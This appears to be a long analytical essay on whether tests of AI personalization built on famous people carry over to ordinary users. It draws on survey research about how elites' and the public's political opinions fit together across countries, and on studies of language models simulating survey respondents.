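A biased sample can be good enough for some purposes and useless for others. According to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), a very large Covid survey on Facebook gave a more biased estimate of the US vaccination rate than a small survey with proper sampling. Reinhart and Tibshirani had already replied to this criticism. They argued that the Facebook survey served its intended purpose well, and that Meng's framework applies only to estimating a figure for the whole population.

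People may draw at least three kinds of conclusions from tests of individual alignment. The first is about the score itself, such as "this method picks the right answer 81% of the time". The second is about ranking, such as "method A is better than method B". The third is that an effect exists, such as "information about the person improves the answers".

The identity also works for rankings. For each person, let D be method A's score minus method B's. Replacing G with D gives the error in A's lead:

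$$\text{lead in the test} - \text{lead among users} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R, D)}{E(R)}$$

If fame raises both methods' scores by the same amount, it cancels out of D, so the lead is correct even though both scores are too high. The ranking can be wrong only if fame helps one method more than the other by enough to erase the lead.

This may be why rankings have often held up in computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the dataset by the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their order stayed the same. Sixteen models also kept nearly the same order on other image-recognition tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that claims about rankings have much better support than claims about absolute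 scores.

Results in other fields are more mixed. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for sorting library records, ranks models much as two collections of real records do, with early correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 between the rankings. But *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically move six or seven places between tests of common sense and the practical tasks people might use those tests to choose a model for. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of software that reads images from swallowed capsule cameras, the ranking on one dataset closely matched that on a second but not a third. One model came eighth on the original dataset and second on another, so a tester who had carried forward only the top few models would have missed it.

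Model rankings also vary among ordinary users, more by age than by ethnicity or politics. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British users aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The median age in WikiPersona is 57, so even if fame made no difference, a test on people of that age could pick the wrong model for a 25-year-old.

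Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found similar shifts between regions with an earlier generation of models. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. The subject of the conversation also mattered. Zephyr, the small model that Tang and colleagues later used, did well when people chose controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything. A score can therefore depend on which questions are selected as well as which people, and Tang and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people would disagree.

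### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose method A relies on what the model already knows about a person, and method B on examples of the person's past choices. Method A has the scores from the worked example. Method B scores 0.76 on coherent people and 0.64 on others, whether or not they are famous. A third method, giving everyone the most popular answer, scores 0.54 on coherent people in the test and 0.59 on the others. It scores 0.04 higher on ordinary people of each type, because their tastes are closer to the average.

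| | Test | After reweighting | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (what the model already knows) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Method B (the person's examples) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Most popular answer for everyone | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Method A beats method B by 0.07 on the test and still leads after reweighting, but it is 0.05 worse for ordinary users. A developer who relied on either the test or the reweighted results would choose the wrong method. For these users, method A is also slightly worse than not personalizing at all, although it beat the popular answer by 0.26 on the test.

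In WikiPersona, giving the model a person's name worked about as well as giving it a description GPT-4 wrote from examples. That result would probably not hold for ordinary users, because their names would give the model almost no information. The comparison between descriptions that Zephyr and GPT-4 wrote from the same examples is more likely to hold, since both models had the same information to work from. Even so, GPT-4 may have an advantage with famous people if it is better at recognizing them from a few revealing questions.

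Scores from small samples are also noisy. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. WikiPersona has half as many people, though it includes far more questions about each.

Showing that an effect exists requires the fewest assumptions. If a method improves answers for 50 famous people, it can work for somebody, whatever the rest of the population is like. This is a real finding when nobody knew whether the method could work at all. But people easily go from "it works for somebody" to "it works for users", which requires the gain to hold for ordinary people. In the table, method A's gain doesn't hold for them, and method B's shrinks from 0.19 to 0.04.

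Failures on famous people can carry over to others better than successes do. Famous people should be easy cases for a model because they have long records and well-known opinions, so a method that fails on them has little chance with anyone else. Prompting Zephyr with two examples did not work on WikiPersona, so it would be surprising if two examples from the mechanic worked better. Larger models later did well from a prompt, but that result may not transfer to her.

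## Surveys comparing the opinions of political elites and the public

In the worked example of reweighting, most public figures in the test had political opinions that fit together, while most chatbot users did not. The shares were made up, but political scientists have measured this difference in surveys since the 1950s, mostly in the United States. Much of this work goes back to Philip Converse, who compared politicians with the voters they hoped to represent.

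Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, defined constraint as how well you could predict a person's other attitudes if you knew one of them. For instance, someone who opposed the expansion of Social Security in the 1950s probably also opposed federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Other things equal, a constrained person is therefore an easier test case for a model.

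### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse used two surveys from 1958, one of candidates for the US Congress and one of a national sample of the electorate. Both groups answered comparable questions on four domestic issues (guaranteed jobs, aid to education, fair treatment of Black Americans, and whether government or business should provide things like housing and electric power) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military involvement abroad and isolationism). He then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions went together. These are the averages, ignoring plus and minus signs:

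| Average correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and the person's party | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic policy predicted their opinions on foreign policy slightly better than the public's opinions predicted each other within either field. Party predicted candidates' opinions fairly well but voters' opinions poorly. The gap between candidates and the public was especially wide for the question about housing and power. Its correlations with the questions about guaranteed jobs and aid to education were about 0.6 for candidates and about 0.1 for the public.

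The public sample included graduates and people who followed politics closely, so the correlations for everyone else must have been lower still.

### From a correlation to a guess

Converse's figures are not ordinary correlations. He used a measure called gamma, which compares pairs of people:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs in which the person who is more in favor on one question is also more in favor on the other. D is the number of pairs in which the order reverses. Pairs that tie on either question do not count.

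Suppose two groups of 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, and in both groups 50 people say yes to each question.

| | Group like the candidates | Group like the public |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 32 | 28 |
| No to both | 32 | 28 |
| Yes, then no | 18 | 22 |
| No, then yes | 18 | 22 |
| Gamma | 0.52 | 0.24 |

In the first group, each of the 32 people who said yes twice forms a pair in the same order with each of the 32 who said no twice, so C is 32 × 32 = 1,024. D is 18 × 18 = 324, and gamma is 700/1,348, or 0.52. That is close to the candidates' average on domestic issues, and the second group's 0.24 is close to the public's. Guessing that a person's second answer is the same as their first would be right for 64% of the first group and 56% of the second.

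So constraint helps less than the gap between 0.53 and 0.23 might suggest when the guesser knows only one opinion, but it helps more when the guesser knows several. If each person leans to one side or the other, and each of their opinions independently matches that lean with a fixed probability, the probability must be about 76% to produce the first group in the table and 67% to produce the second. A guesser who knows five opinions and goes with the majority would then be right about 72% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. Knowing each person's lean for certain would raise these figures only to 76% and 67%, because the lean doesn't predict which opinions will go against it.

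Guessing someone's opinions from the pattern among politicians can also be less accurate than guessing at random. Candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to favor involvement abroad, with a gamma of 0.35. Among the public the gamma was −0.17, so people who held one opinion were slightly less likely to hold the other. If answers to both questions were evenly split between yes and no, using the candidates' pattern to guess one opinion from the other would be right about 59% of the time for candidates and 46% for the public. A language model could make the same mistake if it learned which opinions go together from people who write about politics. Converse thought that probably less than 1% of the population commented publicly on politics in his day. Many more people do so online now, but they are still unlikely to be typical.

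The public's opinions were more constrained than the candidates' on at least one pair of issues. The gamma between opinions about school desegregation and opinions about fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs and housing was 0.57 among the public and 0.31 among candidates, although the candidates' question on schools also involved federal funding. Converse's explanation is that most voters answered both questions according to how they felt about one visible group, whereas politicians also had views about the powers of the federal government. A tester who asked only about such groups could therefore find ordinary people easier to predict than politicians.

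### How voters talked about politics

Critics could object that voters had well-organized opinions but weren't good at expressing them in the terms politicians use. Converse had looked at this too, using interviews from the 1956 presidential election in which a national sample described what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. He sorted people by the broadest idea they used in their answers.

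Only 3.5% of voters relied on an abstract standard such as liberal versus conservative. Another 12% mentioned one but either did not rely on it much or did not clearly understand it. The largest share, 45%, judged parties by how they treated groups such as farmers or workers. A further 22% mostly gave credit or blame for peace, war or the state of the economy, and 17.5% did not mention policy at all.

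When interviewers returned to the same sample in 1960 and asked which party was more conservative, and what that meant, 37% could not say what it meant. About 17% gave a broad explanation, such as different attitudes to change or to the welfare state. Many of the others thought it was just about how freely each party spent money.

One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. When asked about electric power and housing, though, he felt strongly that the government should leave them to private business. A persona describing him as a committed socialist would match how he saw himself but lead a model to predict the wrong answer to that question.

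### Answers that changed between interviews

Opinions can correlate weakly across a population because individuals combine them in their own ways. The retired mechanic might want lower taxes, more nurses and no foreign bases, year after year. People like her would lower the correlations in a survey, but a model could easily predict her answers from her earlier ones.

Converse checked whether people gave the same answers when interviewers asked again, usually about two years later. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He had no repeated interviews with politicians, but he guessed that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times, based on how well the candidates' survey answers fit votes in Congress.

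The timing of the changes was also revealing. If people gradually change their minds, an answer from four years ago should be a worse guide to their current view than one from two years ago. Converse found that it was just as good. This is what would happen if some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random, and for the question about housing and power that description fitted almost perfectly. Suppose a share s of people is completely stable and the rest toss a coin:

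$$\text{share on the same side twice} = s + \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

The share of people with a fixed opinion, s, is 0.3 if 13 people in 20 give the same answer twice, and 0.8 under Converse's guess about Congress. If 30% of the public had fixed opinions on a typical issue and the rest chose between two answers at random, a model with complete information about everyone could still predict only 65% of the public's answers. Dividing by test-retest consistency would make the model's score look fairer, but the other 70% would still have no opinion that a chatbot could be aligned to.

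The other issues fitted less well, but Converse still thought people could hold real opinions on some issues. People who had brought up an issue without prompting gave much more stable answers on it. Among people who seemed to have real opinions on both issues in a pair, the correlations between their answers were closer to the candidates'. However, different issues interested different people, and fewer than 20% of the electorate had a settled view on housing and power. An ordinary user may therefore be as predictable as a senator on the one or two subjects she cares about.

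### Noise in the questions or in the opinions

In 1975 the political scientist Christopher Achen offered another explanation, which is that ambiguous survey questions could make people's answers unstable even if their opinions were firm. Such measurement error would also make opinions look less connected than they are. For ordinary correlations, the standard formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

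where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If both questions have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.50 will show up as 0.25. That is nearly as big a drop as the one from Converse's candidates to his public, so noisy questions could in principle explain much of the gap if they were less noisy for politicians.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to remove the noise in survey answers by averaging several questions on the same subject, so that random errors partly cancel out. They argue that the public's opinions are much more stable than they appear from single questions, at least within broad areas such as economic policy. If so, a model with enough of a person's answers could find the opinion underneath the noise, which would help individual alignment.

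Averaging reduces randomness whatever its source, though, so it cannot show whether the randomness came from the questions or from the people answering them. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, looked for a way to tell the two apart. If the questions cause the instability, answers should be about equally unstable for everyone. If many people lack real opinions, the instability should be concentrated among those who don't know which positions belong together, or "what goes with what" in Converse's phrase.

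Freeder and colleagues used interviews with 475 Americans in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging answers to four economic questions, instead of using just one, raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, as the measurement-error account predicts. But there were large differences between the people included in that figure. For each of the four issues, they checked whether respondents could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other in both years.

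| Issues on which the person placed the candidates correctly | Correlation between 1972 and 1976 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

These correlations use the four-question average, so random errors in single answers can't be the main reason for the low figure at the top. Earlier researchers had mostly divided people by general political knowledge, which made much less difference here, with correlations ranging from 0.57 to 0.67. Using several American and British surveys, Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues. The 30% implied by Converse's 13 people in 20 is in the middle of that range.

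A high correlation can also arise when people's opinions are more spread out, and people who know the candidates' positions may be less likely to sit in the middle. Freeder and colleagues got similar results with other measures of stability, which makes this explanation less likely. They do not claim that knowing the positions causes stable opinions, since people who care about an issue may both hold stable opinions on it and learn where the candidates stand.

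*Ideology and American Political Elites*, an article in Public Opinion Quarterly, used attitude scales instead of single questions and still found more constraint among elites than among the public. Measurement error probably exaggerates the gap but does not seem to explain all of it.

### Constraint in today's public

The voters Converse studied were choosing between Dwight Eisenhower and Adlai Stevenson, long before the parties became as polarized as they are now. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, repeated Converse's analysis with more recent interviews and found that the share of Americans whose opinions show ideological constraint had risen sharply.

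Part of the increase comes from people Wattenberg calls policy ideologues. They take positions on at least three policies when they explain what they like and dislike about the parties, but never use words like "liberal" or "conservative". Their opinions are nearly as constrained as those of people who do use such words.

Having thought about politics makes a person's answers more stable, but it doesn't always make one answer a good guide to another. One policy ideologue, a nurse interviewed during the 2016 presidential campaign, agreed with the Democrats on health care, abortion, gay marriage and taxing the wealthy, and with the Republicans on military spending and trade with China. She called herself a moderate, and Wattenberg reasonably treats her beliefs as coherent. But a model that predicted her other views from her view of abortion would get her view of military spending wrong.

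Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, reached a similar conclusion about the trend with a different method. They used repeated surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and statistically separated stable opinions from measurement error. People's preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods, and ideological thinking became more common over time.

Coppock and Green (2020) report in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that other researchers found the increase only among the most politically interested and active people, and that constraint may be higher in some other countries. Their own surveys still show a large gap between elites and the public. They asked 16 questions about railways, taxes, health care for veterans and the financial industry to 2,181 members of an American elite and two online samples of ordinary Americans, recruited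 through Mechanical Turk and Lucid.

| Average correlation between two answers | Elite | Mechanical Turk | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same subject | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| On different subjects | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The two public samples also differ from each other. For opinions on the same subject, the gap between them is twice as large as the gap between Mechanical Turk and the elite, but for opinions on different subjects it is less than half as large. A tester who recruits ordinary people online can therefore get quite different levels of constraint depending on the website, even if no participant is famous. The correlations are not corrected for measurement error, so careless answers may explain some of the difference between the websites.

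*American Politics Is One-Dimensional, But Politicians Are More Constrained* separates two problems that are easy to confuse, a lack of constraint and a need for more dimensions. If people's economic opinions fitted together and their social opinions did too, but the two sets were unrelated, describing them well would take two left-right lines instead of one. If their opinions scatter widely around a single line, a second line won't help. The article concludes that American opinion is of the scattered kind and that politicians scatter less. If so, a developer could not make ordinary people as predictable as politicians by replacing "liberal" in a persona with a pair of labels such as "economically liberal, socially conservative".

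### People who know what their side expects

Some people with mixed opinions know which positions are supposed to go together. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, surveyed 961 Americans who identified as liberal or conservative. They asked participants for their own views on 16 issues and whether others in their camp would approve of their voting for a candidate who held a given position. Some participants could earn $2 by matching the most common answer in their camp, which gave them a reason to report the camp's expectations accurately instead of projecting their own opinions onto it.

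A single left-right factor explained 52% of the variation in what people thought their camp expected, but only 37% of the variation in their own opinions. Almost all liberals (96%) and conservatives (98%) disagreed with their camp on at least one issue. On average, 37% of a liberal's disagreements and 39% of a conservative's were deliberate, meaning the person knew what the camp expected. A camp also does not always have an expectation to defy. For example, conservatives had no majority view on whether other conservatives would approve of more spending on health care.

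This is a problem for a model that has learned what liberals are supposed to think, because it could describe those expected views as accurately as a particular liberal could and still be wrong about what she thinks.

Groenendyk and colleagues also randomized the order of the questions. People who had just thought about their camp's expectations gave opinions closer to those expectations. Some constraint therefore seems to come from pressure to conform, and few people face more of it than politicians.

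### What happens when one opinion changes

Correlations describe opinions at one moment. Converse wrote about another kind of constraint, in which changing one opinion leads a person to change others. Coppock and Green call the first kind static and the second dynamic, and they tested dynamic constraint with experiments.

In the largest survey, participants in the elite and public samples read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. Each piece argued against government waste or interference on one of the survey's four subjects. The articles changed opinions on their own subjects by an average of 0.42 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk, 0.25 on Lucid and 0.22 among the elite. The average changes on the other subjects were 0.004, −0.02 and 0.01, although someone persuaded that the government wastes money on railways might be expected to trust it less with health care too.

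Across all three samples, the effect on other subjects was 1.4% as large as the effect on the article's own subject, with a confidence interval from −8% to 6%. For the elite alone, the interval runs from about −26% to 26%, so a modest effect on other subjects is still possible among elites. Two more experiments with members of the public used opinions that seem more closely linked. In one, mentioning employers' religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, but not more willing to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licenses to same-sex couples.

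These results don't explain why elites' opinions fit together. Coppock and Green suggest that party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticize politicians who are inconsistent. They tested a mild version of this by pointing out the contradiction to survey respondents who wanted a smaller government but more spending on education, or the reverse. Among those who wanted a smaller government, support for spending in five other areas fell by about 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. The effect on those who wanted a larger government was too uncertain to interpret.

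If this explanation is right, a politician's public record may be more consistent than their private views. A model scored against the record could then do well by predicting what the party expects, and the score would overstate how accurately it predicts the person's own views. Ordinary users face less criticism of this kind. When a user changes her mind about one issue, such as railways, a chatbot should not infer that she has changed her mind about another, such as hospitals, and on this evidence it probably shouldn't do so for a senator either.

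### Similar averages with different structure

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued in 2022 that elites and the public are more alike than scholars tend to suppose, drawing on a collection of experiments that researchers had run on both groups. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the groups responded significantly differently to only 19 of the 162 treatments, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

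Guntermann and Lenz found that this result survived many checks, but also that only 28 treatments had a clear effect on the public and only 30 on elites. This weakens the evidence, because a treatment that affects nobody will make any two groups look alike. Elites and the public responded differently to 43% of the treatments that clearly affected the public and 63% of those that clearly affected elites. Both percentages rest on very few cases and are probably too high, because choosing treatments with a large effect in one group favors those where that group responded more strongly by chance. So the experiments do not rule out large differences in how elites and the public respond.

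Kertzer also compared opinions on foreign policy, using surveys of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the range was 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore reflects the demographics of the people who become foreign policy leaders. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation, 0.87, without adjusting for demographics. They used the control groups from the experiments and covered topics beyond foreign policy.

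Kertzer's findings don't contradict Converse, because two groups can have the same average opinions while differing in constraint. Suppose half of politicians and half of voters favor a tax cut, and half of each group favor a larger army. If the same politicians favor both, while voters' two opinions are unrelated, knowing someone's view on tax helps to predict their view on the army only if they are a politician. Kertzer's findings are reassuring for a tester who wants to know what the public thinks on average, but individual alignment depends on telling people apart, and for that constraint matters more than averages.

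### Famous people outside politics

Converse wrote that he would expect the same contrast with the public if the elite consisted of newspaper editors, political writers or any other group that takes an interest in politics. On religious controversies, he expected the clergy's opinions to be more constrained than those of their congregations. On this view, constraint comes from thinking and hearing about a subject, and fame matters only if it comes with an interest in that subject. Actors and athletes may be rich and famous, but their work doesn't require them to know which position on taxes goes with which position on foreign aid.

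Wealth could still matter indirectly. Converse argued that constraint is more common in the upper classes because they have more education and political information. In his data, people who used ideological concepts actively and understood them broadly had nearly 15 years of schooling on average, compared with about eight for those at the other extreme. But wealthy celebrities aren't always highly educated. All five people in WikiPersona's diet group are well off and finished their education with high school, so Converse's findings give no clear reason to expect their opinions to be unusually constrained.

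Evidence on economic elites would ideally come from rich people who vary in how much they follow politics. Coppock and Green's elite sample includes financial industry workers, but combines them with congressional staff, journalists and political professionals. In the sample as a whole, 96% had a college degree and 97% read the news at least daily. The sample's higher correlations could therefore come from education, attention to the news or working in politics. We can't tell from them whether rich people who ignore politics have more constrained opinions than poor people who ignore it.

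A test set of famous people is therefore likely to mix people with different levels of constraint. Bernie Sanders and Rand Paul are probably far more constrained than most chatbot users. Halle Berry and Serena Williams may be no more constrained than the mechanic, and could be less so if she follows politics closely. Leakage may still give a model an unfair advantage with all four, but that would need a different correction.

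### From structure to a model's score

The surveys give good reason to believe that politicians' opinions are more structured than the public's. Whether models score worse on the public as a result depends on what the tester asks and what information the model has.

Unstructured opinions can be easy to predict if most people share them. Suppose 80% of the public agree with a statement, and their answers are unrelated to their other opinions. A model that predicts "agree" for everyone will be right 80% of the time. Now suppose politicians split evenly on the same statement, and their opinions are as constrained as those of Converse's candidates. A model that predicts each politician's answer from one of their other opinions will be right about 64% of the time. The model would score higher on the public without using any information about individuals.

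A model can also predict a person's opinions without relying on constraint if its records already include them. If the nurse has told a chatbot what she thinks about trade with China, the model doesn't need to infer this from her view of abortion. Constraint matters most when the personal record is short and doesn't cover the subject of the question. That may describe many ordinary users, but most of their questions have little to do with politics, and knowing the mechanic's party or her view of the welfare state would not help much with a question about her gearbox.

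To find out how much constraint affects scores, a tester would have to compare people who differ in constraint but are otherwise alike. The tester could use only people who aren't famous, give the model equally long records of their answers, and check whether it scores higher for those whose opinions fit together. Comparing senators with ordinary users wouldn't isolate the effect of constraint, because senators also have longer records and appear in the training data. Strong partisans and moderates can roughly stand in for people with more and less constraint, and researchers have begun to compare them using digital twins.

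## Surveys outside the United States and Western Europe

Most surveys comparing politicians with the public are American. In the United States, support for free markets tends to go with traditional views on abortion and immigration, and support for redistribution with progressive ones. A model that has learned from American politics will have picked up these combinations, but many chatbot users live in countries where they are weaker, missing or reversed.

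### Economic and cultural opinions in 99 countries

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) ran the largest test of this in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* They used the World Values Survey, in which people around the world have answered similar questions since the early 1980s. Their data cover 325,802 people in 99 countries between 1989 and 2014.

Three of their measures were cultural: sexual morality (views on abortion and homosexuality), immigration, and women's role in the workforce. Two were economic: social welfare (views on inequality and on the government's duty to provide for people) and private versus government ownership of business. They correlated each cultural measure with each economic measure within each country. A positive correlation means that people with right-wing cultural views tend to have right-wing economic views, as in the American package.

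| Pair of opinions | Average correlation | Countries with a significant positive correlation | Countries with a significant negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality and welfare | −0.027 | 15% | 38% |
| Sexual morality and ownership | −0.023 | 21% | 35% |
| Immigration and welfare | −0.046 | 11% | 47% |
| Immigration and ownership | −0.058 | 7% | 58% |
| Women's role and welfare | −0.013 | 12% | 37% |
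| Women's role and ownership | −0.023 | 8% | 34% |

More cultural conservatives leaned left on economics than leaned right. Malka and colleagues describe this as a contrast between protection and freedom. Some people want both traditional norms and a government that shields them from poverty, while others want to be left alone in both respects.

The reversal was strongest in formerly communist countries. Depending on the pair, the correlation was significantly negative in 52% to 84% of them and significantly positive in at most 7%. Elsewhere, negative correlations outnumbered positive ones for five of the six pairs. The exception was sexual morality and business ownership, which correlated positively in 28% of countries and negatively in 23%.

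The American pattern appeared mainly among people who took a strong interest in politics and lived in richer or less traditional countries. Even among them, the relationship was only slightly positive or flat. Malka and colleagues think these people learn to combine these views from parties and the media. By contrast, people with less education and income tended to be further right on culture but further left on economics, as did people who valued security and tradition. These associations don't prove what causes the pattern.

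In many countries, politicians line up from left to right on both kinds of issue. Replacing American senators with politicians from those countries would make a test set more international, but the tester could still overestimate how well a model predicts the public there. In formerly communist Europe, even competition between parties often doesn't follow the American pattern.

All of these correlations are small, partly because the questions are noisy. The two questions in the welfare measure had an average correlation of only 0.22 with each other, and the two on sexual morality 0.41. Correcting for this noise would change the average correlation between sexual morality and welfare from −0.027 to about −0.06, which is still close to zero. The review article *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020) describes a stronger connection, with cultural and economic opinions often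 moderately and sometimes strongly correlated, but it also reports that the direction varies between countries.

### A respondent who breaks the American pattern

Elena is a hypothetical retired seamstress in Bulgaria who thinks abortion and homosexuality are never justifiable and wants strict limits on immigration. A model is given these three opinions and has to predict her answers to three economic questions from the World Values Survey, each on a scale from 1 to 10. If it relies on the American package, it will predict that she favors free markets because she is culturally conservative. The answers below are invented.

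| Question | Elena's answer | Guess from the American package | Guessing 5 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes should be more equal (1) or reward individual effort more (10) | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| More business should be private (1) or government-owned (10) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| The government (1) or people themselves (10) should take more responsibility for providing for people | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| **Accuracy** | | **0.37** | **0.67** |

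The guesses from the American package are off by 6, 5 and 6 points on scales with a range of 9, so accuracy is 1 − 17/27, or 0.37. Guessing 5 every time, without using any information about Elena, would have been much more accurate. A test on American senators wouldn't reveal this, because the same inference is usually correct for them.

The mistake can also happen in the other direction. If Elena tells a chatbot that the state should take back the local factory, the chatbot might wrongly assume she is progressive on gay rights too. People with her mix of views are not rare in Western Europe either, where political scientists call them "left authoritarians".

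Telling the model that Elena is Bulgarian would help only a little. Suppose two yes-or-no opinions each split the population in half and have a correlation of r. The share of people whose opinions fit the American package is then

$$\frac{1 + r}{2}$$

The most negative average correlation in formerly communist countries was −0.118, between views on immigration and business ownership. With that correlation, 44% of people would fit the American package, 22% on the left and 22% on the right. Another 28% would share Elena's combination, and 28% would want both open borders and private business. A model that reversed the American package for everyone in these countries would be right only 56% of the time. Elena's economic opinions might not predict each other well either. With a correlation of 0.22, like that between the two welfare questions, a model could predict one answer from the other about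 61% of the time.

How often models make this mistake with real people is unknown. Studies that score models on individuals in other countries break the results down by country, continent, age or sex, but not by how people combine economic and cultural views. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) comes closer by checking whether the same answers go together in models as in people, using survey data from six countries, including Iran and China. But it calculates the models' correlations across repeated runs, and a run doesn't correspond to any particular respondent.

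### The argument about Western samples

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in 2010 that behavioral scientists were drawing conclusions about all of humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. People in these societies were unusual on many measures, including visual perception and ideas of fairness.

The main reply is that an unusual sample can still reveal something general, because the same psychological processes may operate in populations with different averages. Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018, supports this to some extent. It repeated 28 psychology experiments with people from 36 countries and territories and found little difference between the results from more and less WEIRD places.

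That reply is weaker for individual alignment, where a model uses one of a person's opinions to predict another. Malka and colleagues found that the relationship between opinions can change direction from country to country. Even if an experiment works in both Ohio and Bulgaria, Elena's view of abortion may not predict her view of taxes the way an Ohioan's might.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina meet the criteria for "WEIRD" but are not usually considered Western. A model that does well in South Korea could therefore still do badly in a non-Western country that doesn't meet the criteria, such as Nigeria.

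### How well models match groups

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models asked to answer as a "typical person" give answers that resemble those of Catholic Europe on a standard map of the world's values and vary much less than people's answers do.

Naming a country in the persona moves the answers towards that country's average. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested two small open models on the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. When the models were given only a person's sex, age and birth year, their country averages were unrelated to the real ones (the median correlation across questions was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, but further details about the person brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the real answers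 from neighboring countries came closer to each country's true level than the models did.

A model can match a country's average opinion and still get the differences within the country wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 invented Korean personas eight two-option policy questions and compared the results with national surveys. Their main model was GPT-6-sol, released by OpenAI in 2026. For each question, they checked whether the model correctly predicted which of two demographic groups, such as older and younger people, was more in favor.

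The model matched the direction of the real gap in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and produced a tie in 10, which is no better than chance. One question was whether to tackle environmental problems with tougher penalties or voluntary efforts. Among real Koreans, people aged 60 and over were slightly more likely to favor penalties than those under 30, by 53% to 49%. Among the personas, older people were less likely to favor them, by 32% to 39%. A real gap this small could be partly sampling error, but the model did no better on the 39 comparisons where the real gap was more than 5 points, matching 14 and reversing 19.

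The personas were also too similar to each other. All of them preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave payments, compared with 61% of real respondents. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same top two options 46% to 47% of the time, while two real people who matched on those traits did so 4% to 8% of the time.

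The model's average error was 33 percentage points on a smaller set of questions for American personas, compared with 31 for the Korean ones, so the study doesn't support the conclusion that the model is accurate for Americans but not for Koreans. Newer models weren't reliably more accurate either, since GPT-4.1-mini, a much older and smaller model, had an average error of 30 points on the Korean questions.

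The models also did much better at ordering groups in another part of the study. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the records of real people who took part in a 2017 Korean consultation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The six models each got the direction right in 17 to 21 of the 21 gaps between groups that were larger than 5 points. It may have helped that the personas included the party each person supported and that nuclear power was a prominent issue. The models' estimates of the share of each group in favor were still off by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

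### How well models match individuals

The 640 Korean personas are fictional, so there is nobody to say whether any one of them gave the right answer.

Wang compared the models' predictions with the European respondents' actual answers and found that the models could barely tell people in the same country apart. With countries and questions pooled, the study had enough data to detect a correlation as low as 0.02, so a small sample can't explain the result. The models were no better at predicting individuals in the countries whose averages they got right.

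*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the same procedure on an American survey and on the World Values Survey in 63 countries. It compared four models with a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among other people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best model and the table were both right 59% of the time. On the international questions, the table was right 39% of the time and the best model 28%.

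Differences in the questions and personas make it hard to compare the results for Americans with those for everyone else. Most of the international questions used 10-point scales, where an exact match is harder, while the American ones had two to four options. The American personas also included party and political views. When Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses, the gap on the international questions looked much smaller, with the best model off by an average of 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table also had the advantage of being built from thousands of real answers to the same questions.

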